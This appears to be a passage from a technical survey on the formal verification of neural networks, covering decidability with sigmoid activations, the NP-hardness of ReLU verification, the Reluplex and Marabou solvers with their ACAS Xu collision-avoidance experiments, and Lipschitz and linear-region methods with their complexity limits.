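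The distinction matters less for the running time of a complete verifier, because a program that always answers one of the two questions also answers the other. It matters more for what the user can check afterwards, since the full evidence for a "holds" answer may be too long to write down.

### Smooth activation functions

Many networks use other activation functions. Albarghouthi notes that nearly any function that isn't a polynomial gives a network the same ability to approximate continuous functions. A common choice is the sigmoid,

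σ(z) = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ)

which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, but a sigmoid is curved everywhere, so no number of case splits turns the problem into linear programs. It isn't even known whether verification of such networks is decidable in general, meaning that some program would always reach the correct verdict in a finite time.

The question is related to one that Alfred Tarski posed around 1950. He had shown that a program can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and logical words such as "for every", and he asked whether this is still possible when statements may also use the exponential function eˣ. The answer is still unknown. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that it is possible if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This unproved conjecture limits which algebraic equations numbers and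 their exponentials can satisfy. Berarducci and Gallinaro describe the possible statements more explicitly in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026), but they still have to assume the conjecture.

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that Tarski's problem is equivalent to the decidability of verification for networks that may combine the activation functions ReLU, sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the rarer NLReLU, which returns ln(1 + max(0, z)).

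Translating a network into a statement about exponentials is easy. Wherever the network computes y = σ(z), one writes

(eᶻ + 1) · y = eᶻ

and the other functions have similar equations. A program that solved Tarski's problem would therefore also verify these networks.

For the other direction, Isac and colleagues had to express multiplication and exponentials using only the four activation functions. The key is an identity that holds for every x between 0 and 1:

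σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln(x)

Here σ⁻¹(x) is ln(x) − ln(1 − x), and 2·tanh⁻¹(x) is ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x), so everything except ln(x) cancels. Logarithms then give multiplication, because ln(a·b) = ln(a) + ln(b). A complete verifier for all four functions could therefore answer every question in Tarski's problem.

The identity needs NLReLU for the term ln(1 + x), and few networks use that function. For a network with only sigmoids, a positive answer to Tarski's problem would make verification decidable, but a negative answer would leave the question open. *Verisig* (2018) shows that verification is decidable for networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoids, under mild assumptions on their weights. For some other smooth functions, including the Gaussian e^(−z²) and the arctangent, *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) cites results by Wurm that exact verification is at least as hard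 as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is at least as hard as any in NP, and complexity theorists suspect that it is harder.

I think undecidability is a minor problem in practice, because for a simple limit on the output it only matters when the largest output equals the limit exactly. Suppose a sigmoid network should never exceed 2 on some box of inputs. A program can test finer and finer grids of points and use a bound on the network's slope to cover the gaps between them. It will eventually find a counterexample if the largest output is 2.001 and a proof if it is 1.999, but it will run forever if the largest output is exactly 2.

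*Verisig* notes that the problem becomes decidable once all conditions are loosened by some small fixed amount δ. According to Isac and colleagues, finding the largest output of a sigmoid network with a tolerance is NP-complete, just as it is for ReLU networks. So smooth activation functions don't avoid the difficulty, but with a tolerance they add little to it in theory.

Rounded arithmetic can make verification harder. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verifying quantized networks, which compute with numbers of only a few bits, is PSPACE-hard for properties stated in terms of those bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains both NP and coNP.

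### How much does the worst case matter?

Engineers don't build flight controllers by translating logical formulas, and the weights of a trained network are not exactly −1, ½ and 1. Katz and colleagues note that solvers for NP-complete problems often perform reasonably well in practice.

The simplex method for linear programs takes exponential time on some specially constructed problems but is fast on nearly all real ones. Spielman and Teng explained this in 2004 with smoothed analysis, in which an adversary picks the problem and random noise then changes every number in it slightly. On average over the noise, the simplex method takes polynomial time, because its slow cases depend on exact coincidences among the numbers. If the networks that are hard to verify also depended on such coincidences, the noise in ordinary training might be enough to make verification easy.

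Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that adding random noise to a network's parameters does not, in general, make exact verification easy. In the paper's model, an adversary chooses a ReLU network, and each weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation. The noisy numbers are rounded to a fixed number of binary digits and kept between −2 and 2. The input set and the limit on the output do not change. The verifier must always be correct, but only its average running time over the noise has to be polynomial.

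According to the theorem, no sound and complete verifier achieves this for every network the adversary might choose, unless BPP contains NP. BPP is the class of problems that a randomized program can solve in polynomial time with a limited chance of error, and few researchers expect it to contain NP. The result already holds for noise of σ = 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, in networks with one hidden layer whose original weights lie between −1 and 1.

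A translation like Sälzer and Lange's wouldn't be enough to prove this, because satisfying one more clause changes the network's output by only 1, while the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of weights. In a large network, that effect could easily exceed 1.

Soltanalian therefore started from a stronger result on 3-SAT by Johan Håstad, which shows that it is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas that some assignment satisfies completely from formulas where every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The new network uses four ReLUs per clause, and its largest output is exactly a third of the largest number of clauses that a single assignment can make true. Allowing inputs between 0 and 1 does not raise this maximum, because rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the output.

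With 1,000 clauses, the largest output is 333.3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 300 for the other formulas. A limit halfway between them, at 316.7, leaves a margin of 16.7 on each side. By Soltanalian's bounds, the noise shifts the output by no more than about 9 on average, and the chance that it changes the verdict is at most e^(−m/8), which is negligible for 1,000 clauses. A verifier that was fast on average could then solve these 3-SAT problems. One would translate the formula, add the noise and run the verifier with a time limit.

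In a numerical check, Soltanalian compared networks whose margin grew with their size to networks whose margin stayed fixed. As the networks became 128 times larger, the noise level at which the proof's guarantee held half the time stayed near 0.0011 with a growing margin but fell below 0.00001 with a fixed one.

The theorem rules out one explanation for why real networks might be easier to check than the worst case, but it doesn't show that they are hard to check. Soltanalian writes that it makes no prediction about trained networks, and the noise is so small compared with the weights that the noisy network still closely resembles a translated formula. Training might move networks much further from such cases than this noise does. Fast methods could also still exist for networks with a fixed number of inputs, a special architecture, or wide margins after training.

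How hard it is to verify a particular trained network is therefore an empirical question. Much depends on how many of its ReLUs are unstable, meaning active for some inputs the property allows and inactive for others. A ReLU that is active for every allowed input is a linear unit, and one that is always inactive can be deleted. With 10 unstable ReLUs there are at most 1,024 linear programs to solve, even if the network has thousands of stable ones, but with 30 there may be about a billion.

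Some early verifiers considered only input regions so small that no ReLU was unstable, which made the problem linear but left most of the input set unchecked. Katz and colleagues wanted to cover larger sets and found that their search could also ignore many of the unstable ReLUs.

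## How Reluplex works and what it proved

Before 2017, verifiers relied on simplifications. One approach replaced each sigmoid with a chain of straight segments and passed the result to a general-purpose solver. If the solver returned a counterexample that didn't work on the real network, the tool used finer segments and ran the solver again. Katz and colleagues describe this approach as limited to 20 hidden units. Another approach checked robustness only at a finite set of points around an input. Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", needed no such approximations and handled networks with 300 ReLUs in six layers.

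### The simplex method

The simplex method is a standard way to solve linear programs. It keeps a current value and lower and upper bounds for each variable, along with a table of equations called the tableau. The current values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their bounds. The method tries to bring those values within bounds.

An extra variable turns any linear condition into an equation with bounds. For example, x + y ≥ 1.5 becomes the equation s = x + y with a lower bound of 1.5 on s. Every variable starts at 0, which satisfies the equation but not the bound.

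Each equation has one variable alone on its left side. These are the basic variables, and their values follow from the values of the others. The method can do two things:

- An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic ones.
- A pivot swaps a basic variable with a non-basic one from its equation. For instance, s = x + y becomes x = s − y, and s − y then replaces x in every other equation.

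Suppose that x and y must lie between 0 and 1. At the start s is 0, which is too small, but s is basic, so the method can't change it directly. It pivots s with x and raises s to 1.5. This makes x 1.5, which is too large, so the method pivots x with y, which gives y = s − x, and lowers x to 1. Now y is 0.5, and all three variables are within their bounds.

If s had to be at least 3, the same steps would leave y at 2. To bring y down, the method would have to lower s or raise x, but s would already be at its lower bound and x at its upper bound, so it would report that no solution exists. With suitable rules for choosing the variables, the simplex method always either finds a solution or reports that none exists.

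### Repairing ReLUs before splitting them

Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. The tableau contains only the network's linear equations. Reluplex stores the rule that the output equals max(0, input) separately, and the variables' current values may violate it temporarily.

Reluplex first uses the simplex method to bring all variables within their bounds. If every ReLU's output then equals max(0, input), the values describe a real run of the network and the search has found a solution. Otherwise, Reluplex picks a ReLU that violates this rule and repairs it, either by setting the output to max(0, input) or by changing the input to match the output. If the variable it needs to change is basic, it pivots first. A repair may push other variables out of bounds, so Reluplex runs the simplex method again, which may cause the same ReLU or a different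 one to violate the rule.

Such a search could repeat itself forever. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and makes a case split when the count reaches five, a number that worked well in experiments. In one case the ReLU is active and its input gets a lower bound of 0, and in the other it is inactive and its input gets an upper bound of 0. Splits guarantee that the search ends, but in the worst case Reluplex has to split on every ReLU, which is no better than plain enumeration. Its advantage over enumeration depends on how many ReLUs never need a split.

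Katz and colleagues illustrate the method with a network of two ReLUs, p and q. It has an input x and an output y, and its equations are

p_in = x, q_in = −x, y = p_out + q_out

The example network computes the absolute value of its input. The Reluplex paper describes it as returning its input unchanged, which is true when the input is not negative. The task is to find an input between 0 and 1 whose output is between 0.5 and 1. Such an input would be a counterexample to the property "for every input between 0 and 1, the output is below 0.5".

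Reluplex allows the equations to fail temporarily by adding an extra variable to each and setting both of that variable's bounds to 0. For the equation p_in = x, the extra variable is a = p_in − x, so its value is the amount by which the equation fails.

| Step | x | p_in | p_out | q_in | q_out | y | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
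| 1. Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y differs from p_out + q_out |
| 2. Raise p_out | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p_out differs from max(0, p_in) |
| 3. Repair p by raising p_in | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p_in differs from x |
| 4. Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | q_in differs from −x |
| 5. Lower q_in | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

Steps 2, 4 and 5 each consist of a pivot and an update. The search ends with the input 0.5 after repairing one ReLU and without splitting into cases. Enumeration would have started by listing four combinations of states.

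### Tighter bounds and fewer splits

When a property holds, Reluplex has to rule out every combination of states, and repairs alone can't do that. It rules out many of them at once by deriving tighter bounds. Any equation in the tableau gives bounds on its basic variable. For y = p_out + q_out, y can be at most the sum of the upper bounds of p_out and q_out. For a variable with a negative coefficient, the sum uses the variable's lower bound instead.

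This makes splitting unnecessary for the network f(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y), with x and y between −1 and 1. Suppose we look for an input where the output is at least 2.1. Neither ReLU can return more than 2, so each must return at least 0.1. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so both must be active, and the output is 2x. But 2x is at most 2, so no such input exists. The same argument works for any number above 2, so the output never exceeds 2. The proof by enumeration used four linear programs to show the same thing.

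Each derivation takes time, so most simplex programs use this technique sparingly. Reluplex uses it often, because it never has to split a ReLU whose state it can settle this way. It tightens the bounds of one variable after every pivot and goes through all the equations once every few thousand pivots. On the collision avoidance networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others.

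Reluplex also uses bounds to identify which splits caused a contradiction. Suppose it has made eight nested splits and finds a variable whose lower bound is above its upper bound. If the contradiction follows from the first five splits alone, trying the alternatives to splits 6, 7 and 8 would lead to the same contradiction, so Reluplex undoes all three at once and goes back to split 5. Solvers for logical formulas have long used this technique, called conflict analysis.

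Another shortcut speeds up the search for counterexamples. If a ReLU's input can be negative only by a tiny amount, Reluplex can ignore the negative values and treat the ReLU as active. Any counterexample it finds is real, but it may miss one among the values it ignored.

### The collision avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It compares the aircraft's position and speed with those of an intruder and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

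The original system looks up its advisory in a table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains that an optimization program scored every advisory in a very large number of situations, which produced hundreds of gigabytes of data. Even after the system's designers removed most of the entries, the table covered 120 million situations and took up more than 2 GB. Older certified aircraft computers would need something under about 120 MB.

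Julian and colleagues first trained a single network to imitate the table. That network took up only 2.4 MB but needed 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. They then trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Only one network runs at a time, which made the system slightly faster than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had about as many near collisions as the table, roughly 1.5 per 10,000.

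Katz and colleagues, who include Julian and Kochenderfer, verified an early prototype of these 45 networks, which together take up less than 3 MB. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers of 50. The five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the direction in which it lies, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are the scores of the advisories, and the lowest score wins. (The small networks that Julian and colleagues describe have 45 units per layer, and there the highest score wins.)

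### Five general solvers

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five existing programs on eight simple queries about two of the networks. Four were SMT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula about numbers can be true. The fifth, Gurobi, is a commercial solver for linear programs and problems with whole-number variables. For each query, the program had to find an input for which one chosen output was at least a given value, and such an input always existed. The time limit was four hours.

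| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 34 minutes and 2 hours 43 minutes |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on the three queries that Gurobi solved. Judging by its logs, it seems to have succeeded when it could find a solution without a case split, and run out of time whenever it had to split. The SMT solvers could not directly represent a ReLU, and they used exact arithmetic, while Reluplex used faster rounded arithmetic that made its answers somewhat less certain.

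The test measures how quickly the solvers find an input when one exists, not how quickly they prove that none exists, which is usually harder.

### Ten properties

In the main experiment, Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks and tried to prove each one by having Reluplex search for counterexamples. For properties tested on several networks, their results table gives the total time and number of splits, excluding queries that timed out.

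| | Property | Networks | Verdict | Hours | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder far away and much slower: the score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | holds on 41, time-out on 4 | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 36 | violated on 35, holds on 1 | 23.0 | 372,903 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds on all | 7.8 | 52,080 |
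| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying the same way but slower: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds on all | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | holds | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | time-out | – | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11.1 | 116,697 |
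| 9 | Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | holds | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| 10 | Intruder very far away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 5.5 | 88,520 |

In total, Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples and left five queries undecided. The decided queries took about ten days of computation.

All 45 networks are the same size, but proof times varied widely. Proving property 4 took about five minutes per network, while proving property 6 took more than two days for a single network. The 41 proofs of property 1 took 394,517 seconds in total and averaged about two hours and forty minutes each.

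Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, ran these networks on a desktop computer and measured an average of 1.6 microseconds per input. At that speed, a computer could test about six billion random inputs in the time an average proof of property 1 takes. If all of them passed, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in two billion inputs violate the property, whereas the proof shows that none do.

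Property 7 covers almost the whole range of every input, including all directions and headings. Katz and colleagues attribute the time-out to this large input set and to the particular network.

The counterexample to property 8 shows the same contradiction between the network and the lookup table that simulations had already revealed. Boniol and colleagues have since checked the ten properties on lookup tables and found that property 8 holds there when the previous advisory is "weak left". So the fault seems to come from the network's imperfect copy of the table.

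Property 2 failed for a different reason. It applies to networks whose previous advisory was a turn, and on 35 of those 36, Reluplex found a distant, slow intruder for which "clear of conflict" had the worst score. Katz and colleagues consider this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may keep recommending one even if the intruder is far away. The counterexamples were correct, but the property was stricter than the engineers needed.

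For the other properties, the tables conflict less with Reluplex's results than they first appear to. Boniol and colleagues point out that the tables violate several of the ten properties, including some that Reluplex had proved for networks. But the tables violate properties 5 and 7 only when the previous advisory was something other than "clear of conflict", and Katz and colleagues tested those two properties only on networks for "clear of conflict". The tables also appear to violate properties 1 and 2, but these properties concern scores, and the compressed tables that Boniol and colleagues checked contain only the final advisories.

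More worryingly, when they compared five of the networks with the tables at every point, the networks agreed with 92% to 99% of the "clear of conflict" entries but only 57% to 70% of the entries that order a turn. These tables may not be the version used in training, since they are larger than the one Julian and colleagues describe. Even so, a network proved to satisfy a few chosen properties can still differ from the table in many other places.

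### Robustness

Katz and colleagues also used Reluplex to check local robustness on one of the networks. They chose five inputs and five distances δ from 0.01 to 0.1. If they scaled the inputs as Julian and colleagues did, a δ of 0.1 is a tenth of each variable's range.

At three of the five inputs, Reluplex proved robustness for every δ up to 0.1. At the other two, it proved robustness for δ = 0.025 and found a counterexample for δ = 0.05. A binary search between these two values could locate the threshold more precisely.

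The time rose steeply with δ. For one of the robust inputs, the proofs took

| δ | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 6 | 221 | 1,331 | 4,344 | 14,560 |

A tenfold increase in δ made the proof about 2,400 times slower. In a larger neighbourhood, more ReLUs are usually active for some inputs and inactive for others, so the search has more cases to check. Finding a counterexample was often easier than proving robustness. At one input, Reluplex found a counterexample for δ = 0.05 in 24 seconds but took 609 seconds to prove robustness for δ = 0.025.

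Reluplex could not prove global robustness for these networks, because the check involves two copies of the network, with 600 ReLUs in total, and Reluplex can't restrict the search to a small neighbourhood. Katz and colleagues proved the property only for small networks.

### Hard in theory, often possible in practice

Later papers often cite Reluplex as evidence that non-linear networks are hard to verify. The strongest support is the NP-completeness theorem, but it concerns only the worst case. The experiments provide separate evidence, since five general solvers failed on most of the simple queries and even Reluplex needed hours for many proofs about networks that are tiny by today's standards.

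The same experiments show that verification can take far less work than the worst case suggests. The successful proofs of property 1 needed about 37,000 splits each, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible cases, and the deepest nesting of splits averaged 47. Reluplex left only five of the 171 queries about the ten properties undecided.

Reluplex itself also caused some of the difficulty. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced ReluVal, a verifier that checked the same properties up to 200 times faster and finished the ones on which Reluplex had timed out. Its successor, Neurify, was up to 5,000 times faster than Reluplex, according to *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018). Both verifiers compute tighter bounds on the network's outputs.

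*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reports a broader comparison of several verifiers on 188 ACAS Xu queries. Reluplex did best among the existing methods tested, solving 79% of the queries with a limit of two hours each. The paper's own best method, which splits the ranges of the inputs instead of the ReLUs, solved 98% within one hour. Part of the gap may come from software, since Reluplex used a potentially slower solver for linear programs.

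*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) reports a proof of property 1 for all 45 networks, so none of the four queries that timed out in 2017 has a counterexample.

The 2017 experiments can't show how the difficulty grows with the size of the network, because all the ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The ten properties are still useful as a test, and Ladner and colleagues list them among the benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition. The competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks, which brings the total for all ten properties to 186 queries.

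### Marabou

The direct successor of Reluplex is a verifier called Marabou, which began as a completely new implementation of the Reluplex procedure with its own simplex program (Wu, Isac and colleagues, *Marabou 2.0*, 2024). At first it supported only ReLUs and the maximum function. Version 2.0 supports more than ten kinds of non-linear functions, but it is guaranteed to be complete only for functions made of linear pieces.

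Marabou now uses a procedure called DeepSoI by default instead of the Reluplex procedure. Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time, and each repair may break others. DeepSoI adds up the violations of all the ReLUs and searches for values that reduce the total. If the total reaches zero, the values give a counterexample. If the search stalls, Marabou splits on the ReLU that seems to affect the total most. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms the older procedure.

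Other improvements reduce the work around this search. Reluplex derives bounds from individual equations, but Marabou also propagates them through the network layer by layer, and repeats this after each split. It also records a split as a change to a variable's bounds, so it never adds new equations to the tableau. This alone cut the running time of the simplex program by more than half. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 queries from four applications, and at least ten times as fast on 263. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou came second overall and first among verifiers that ran only on ordinary processors.

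Some researchers still build on the original procedure. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, presents a Reluplex-based framework for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to every part of an image.

Marabou can also produce evidence for a "holds" verdict. It records the search as a tree that branches at every case split. At the end of each branch, it stores the multipliers that turn the remaining linear conditions into a contradiction, as Farkas's lemma allows. A separate program can then check the tree without repeating the search. Wu and colleagues report certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, with more than 1.46 million branch ends in total, or about 13,000 per certificate. Marabou's own checker confirmed more than 99.99% of the branch ends, and a trusted SMT solver confirmed the rest.

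*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that these certificates can become very large because their size depends heavily on the number of splits. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) made them about ten times smaller on several benchmarks by removing unnecessary parts.

People have used Marabou on systems that are very different from ACAS Xu. One is Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on shared computers. Researchers wanted to verify that no user can get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved this for most of the job profiles they examined, but found violations in others.

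Another team looked for infinite loops in a robot's navigation. They linked several copies of the robot's network, one for each time step, and checked whether the robot could return to its starting state. Marabou found loops in cases where gradient-based searches had found none, and the team later observed such loops in a real robot.

The robot's network had few inputs, so Marabou could divide the range of each input into parts and search them in parallel. By default, it divides a problem this way only if the network has at most ten inputs, and otherwise splits on the ReLUs.

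## What the number of dimensions adds

"High-dimensional" can mean that a network has many inputs, many units, many layers or many weights. The ACAS Xu networks have 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and about 13,000 weights. A network for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values.

The numbers of inputs, units, layers and weights affect verification differently. Only the inputs that the property leaves free count toward the input dimension, so if only eight pixels of an image may change, the dimension is 8, however large the image is. The number of units limits how many case splits a verifier may need. The number of layers matters because a unit in a later layer can switch on and off many times as a single input rises, while a unit in the first hidden layer can switch only once. The number of weights mainly determines how long one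 run of the network takes.

### Testing every point of a grid

A limit on how fast a network's output can change makes it possible to prove a property by testing. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the smallest number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input, measured here by the largest change in any single variable. For the small network f(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y), K is 2. The network returns 0 at (0, 0), and no point of the square is more than 1 away from (0, 0) in either variable, so this single test proves that the output never exceeds 2 on the square.

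Guaranteeing the property usually takes more than one test. If every tested output is at least m below the limit, the property holds as long as every allowed input lies within m/K of a tested one. A grid with spacing 2m/K ensures this. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) uses this kind of argument to obtain guarantees for classifiers from a finite grid.

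A grid with 100 points per axis needs 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ tests for a network with five inputs. At 1.6 microseconds per run, the speed measured for the ACAS Xu networks, these tests take about four and a half hours. For the small colour image, even two points per axis require 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, tests. That grid would also be very coarse, since each test would have to cover a quarter of every variable's range on either side of its point.

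Only the number of free inputs appears in the exponent. Units, layers and weights affect the total time through K and the time per run. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, built a verifier on this observation. With one input, after a test at y, the output at any x is known to be at most f(y) + K·|x − y|. Between two neighbouring tested points, these upper bounds meet at a peak, and the method next tests the point under the highest peak. The search stops when the highest peak is within a chosen tolerance of the highest output found. With several inputs, the method nests one such search inside another.

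Ruan and colleagues' tool took at most 15 seconds on networks with two inputs. Reluplex took 14 minutes on one with 200 units and timed out on all the larger ones. Ruan and colleagues also analysed image classifiers with up to 19 layers, but let only eight pixels vary. For one image of a zero, they found that no values of those pixels lowered the network's confidence in "zero" below 74%.

These results are reliable only if K is high enough. The practical version of the tool estimates K by multiplying the steepest slope between points it has already tested by a safety factor. Ruan and colleagues argue that the estimate becomes high enough as the number of tests approaches infinity, but the search stops after a finite number. If none of those tests landed in a spike two millionths wide, the estimate would be far too low.

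### Finding the rate of change

An upper bound on K is easy to compute by multiplying together the most that each layer can magnify a change. In the small network, the first layer and the output layer can each double a change, so the bound is 4, while the true value is 2. The bound is too high because the two ReLUs can't both respond fully to the same change. Doubling the estimate of K doubles the number of grid points per axis, which multiplies the number of tests by 32 with five inputs and by about 10⁹²⁵ with 3,072.

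Computing K exactly is as hard as verification itself. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that it is NP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. According to Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate even to within a factor almost as large as the size of the network's description, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The easy upper bound remains valid, but in the worst case it can be too high to be useful.

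### Counting linear regions

Unlike a grid search, a verifier can use the network's formula to check each linear region in turn. A linear region is a part of the input space in which no ReLU changes state. The network is a linear function plus a constant in each region, so solving one linear program shows whether a linear property holds there. The total time depends on the number of regions.

Each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches along a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. The small network has two such lines, which cut the square into four regions. A third line can cross at most three of the four, so three ReLUs give at most seven regions instead of eight. In general, n boundaries in d dimensions create at most

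C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. When n is much larger than d, this is roughly nᵈ/d!. For 50 ReLUs and five inputs it is 2,369,936, compared with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations of states. If there are at least as many inputs as ReLUs, all 2ⁿ combinations can occur and the low dimension no longer helps.

Inside one of these regions, the first layer is linear, so the boundaries of the second layer's ReLUs are flat there too. They can cut the region into as many pieces again. Every hidden layer therefore multiplies the count by at most the order of nᵈ. For ℓ layers, counting the output layer, the total is at most of the order of

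n^((ℓ−1)d)

For the ACAS Xu dimensions, with n = 50, ℓ = 7 and d = 5, this is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. Using the exact sum for each layer lowers it to about 10³⁸. Both numbers are far below 2³⁰⁰, which is about 10⁹⁰, but no computer could go through even 10³⁸ regions.

A verifier only has to consider regions that exist. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023) pass the whole input set through the network layer by layer and cut a piece in two only where a ReLU can be in either state (*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*). Even so, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) checked ACAS Xu properties by moving from one region to the next.

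Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, found that typical networks have far fewer regions than the maximum. (They call them activation regions, because two neighbouring ones can happen to have the same linear function.) They proved that in a network with random weights and biases, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

(T·N)ᵈ / d!

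where N is the number of units in the whole network and T is a constant that depends on how steep the units are and how closely the biases cluster. The number of layers doesn't appear. With T = 1, the formula gives 2 × 10¹⁰ for the ACAS Xu dimensions. To create many more regions, a typical unit would have to switch on and off repeatedly, which takes either very steep slopes or very precisely coordinated ones.

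The theorem doesn't guarantee that T stays small during training, so Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on handwritten digits and counted the regions in a plane through the origin and two training images. The count started near N²/2, as the theory predicts for two dimensions, then dipped slightly and recovered. Even when they trained networks to memorize random data, the number of regions usually stayed close to its starting value.

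A network can have few regions in each plane and still have very many in the full space. With N = 10,000 units and d = 784 free inputs, one for each grey value of a scanned digit, Nᵈ/d! is more than 10¹²⁰⁰.

### Can a better algorithm remove the dimension from the exponent?

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a standard assumption, no method is much better in the worst case than the crude one of going through every region.

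They first give an algorithm that lists the regions layer by layer and solves the linear programs. Its running time is n^((ℓ−1)d) multiplied by a polynomial in N, which from here on is the length of the network's description. This is polynomial when the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, but the exponent of n is about 30 for the ACAS Xu dimensions.

A better algorithm would take f(d)·Nᶜ steps, where f may be any function and the exponent c does not depend on d. A problem that has such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable. For d = 20 inputs and N = 1,000, 2ᵈ·N² steps is about 10¹², while Nᵈ steps is 10⁶⁰.

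Froese and colleagues showed that verification is W[1]-hard when parameterized by the input dimension, even for networks with one hidden layer. This rules out any algorithm whose running time is a function of the dimension multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network, however fast that function grows, unless such algorithms also exist for a large class of problems that researchers have failed to solve this way.

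A sharper bound follows from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT with k variables takes time exponential in k. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which would still allow an algorithm with 2^√k steps. If the hypothesis is true, no verifier can handle all networks with one hidden layer and d inputs in f(d)·N^(o(d)) steps, where o(d) stands for anything that grows more slowly than d. The exponent of N therefore has to grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs.

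The proof translates a problem about graphs. Suppose that every node of a graph has one of k colours. The task is to find k nodes, one of each colour, that are all joined to each other. Earlier hardness proofs used one network input per true-or-false variable, so the number of inputs grew with the problem. Here the network gets only k inputs, however many nodes there are, and each input selects a node by its value:

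1. Every node gets its own whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of numbers have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13.
2. For each colour, the network adds a narrow spike of height 1 wherever that colour's input is close to the number of one of its nodes.
3. For each pair of colours, it adds another spike wherever the sum of the two inputs is close to the sum for two joined nodes.

Each spike takes three ReLUs. With three colours, three node spikes and three edge spikes can coincide, so the output reaches 6 if the graph has the required triple. If it has none, at least one spike is missing at every input and the output is at most 5.

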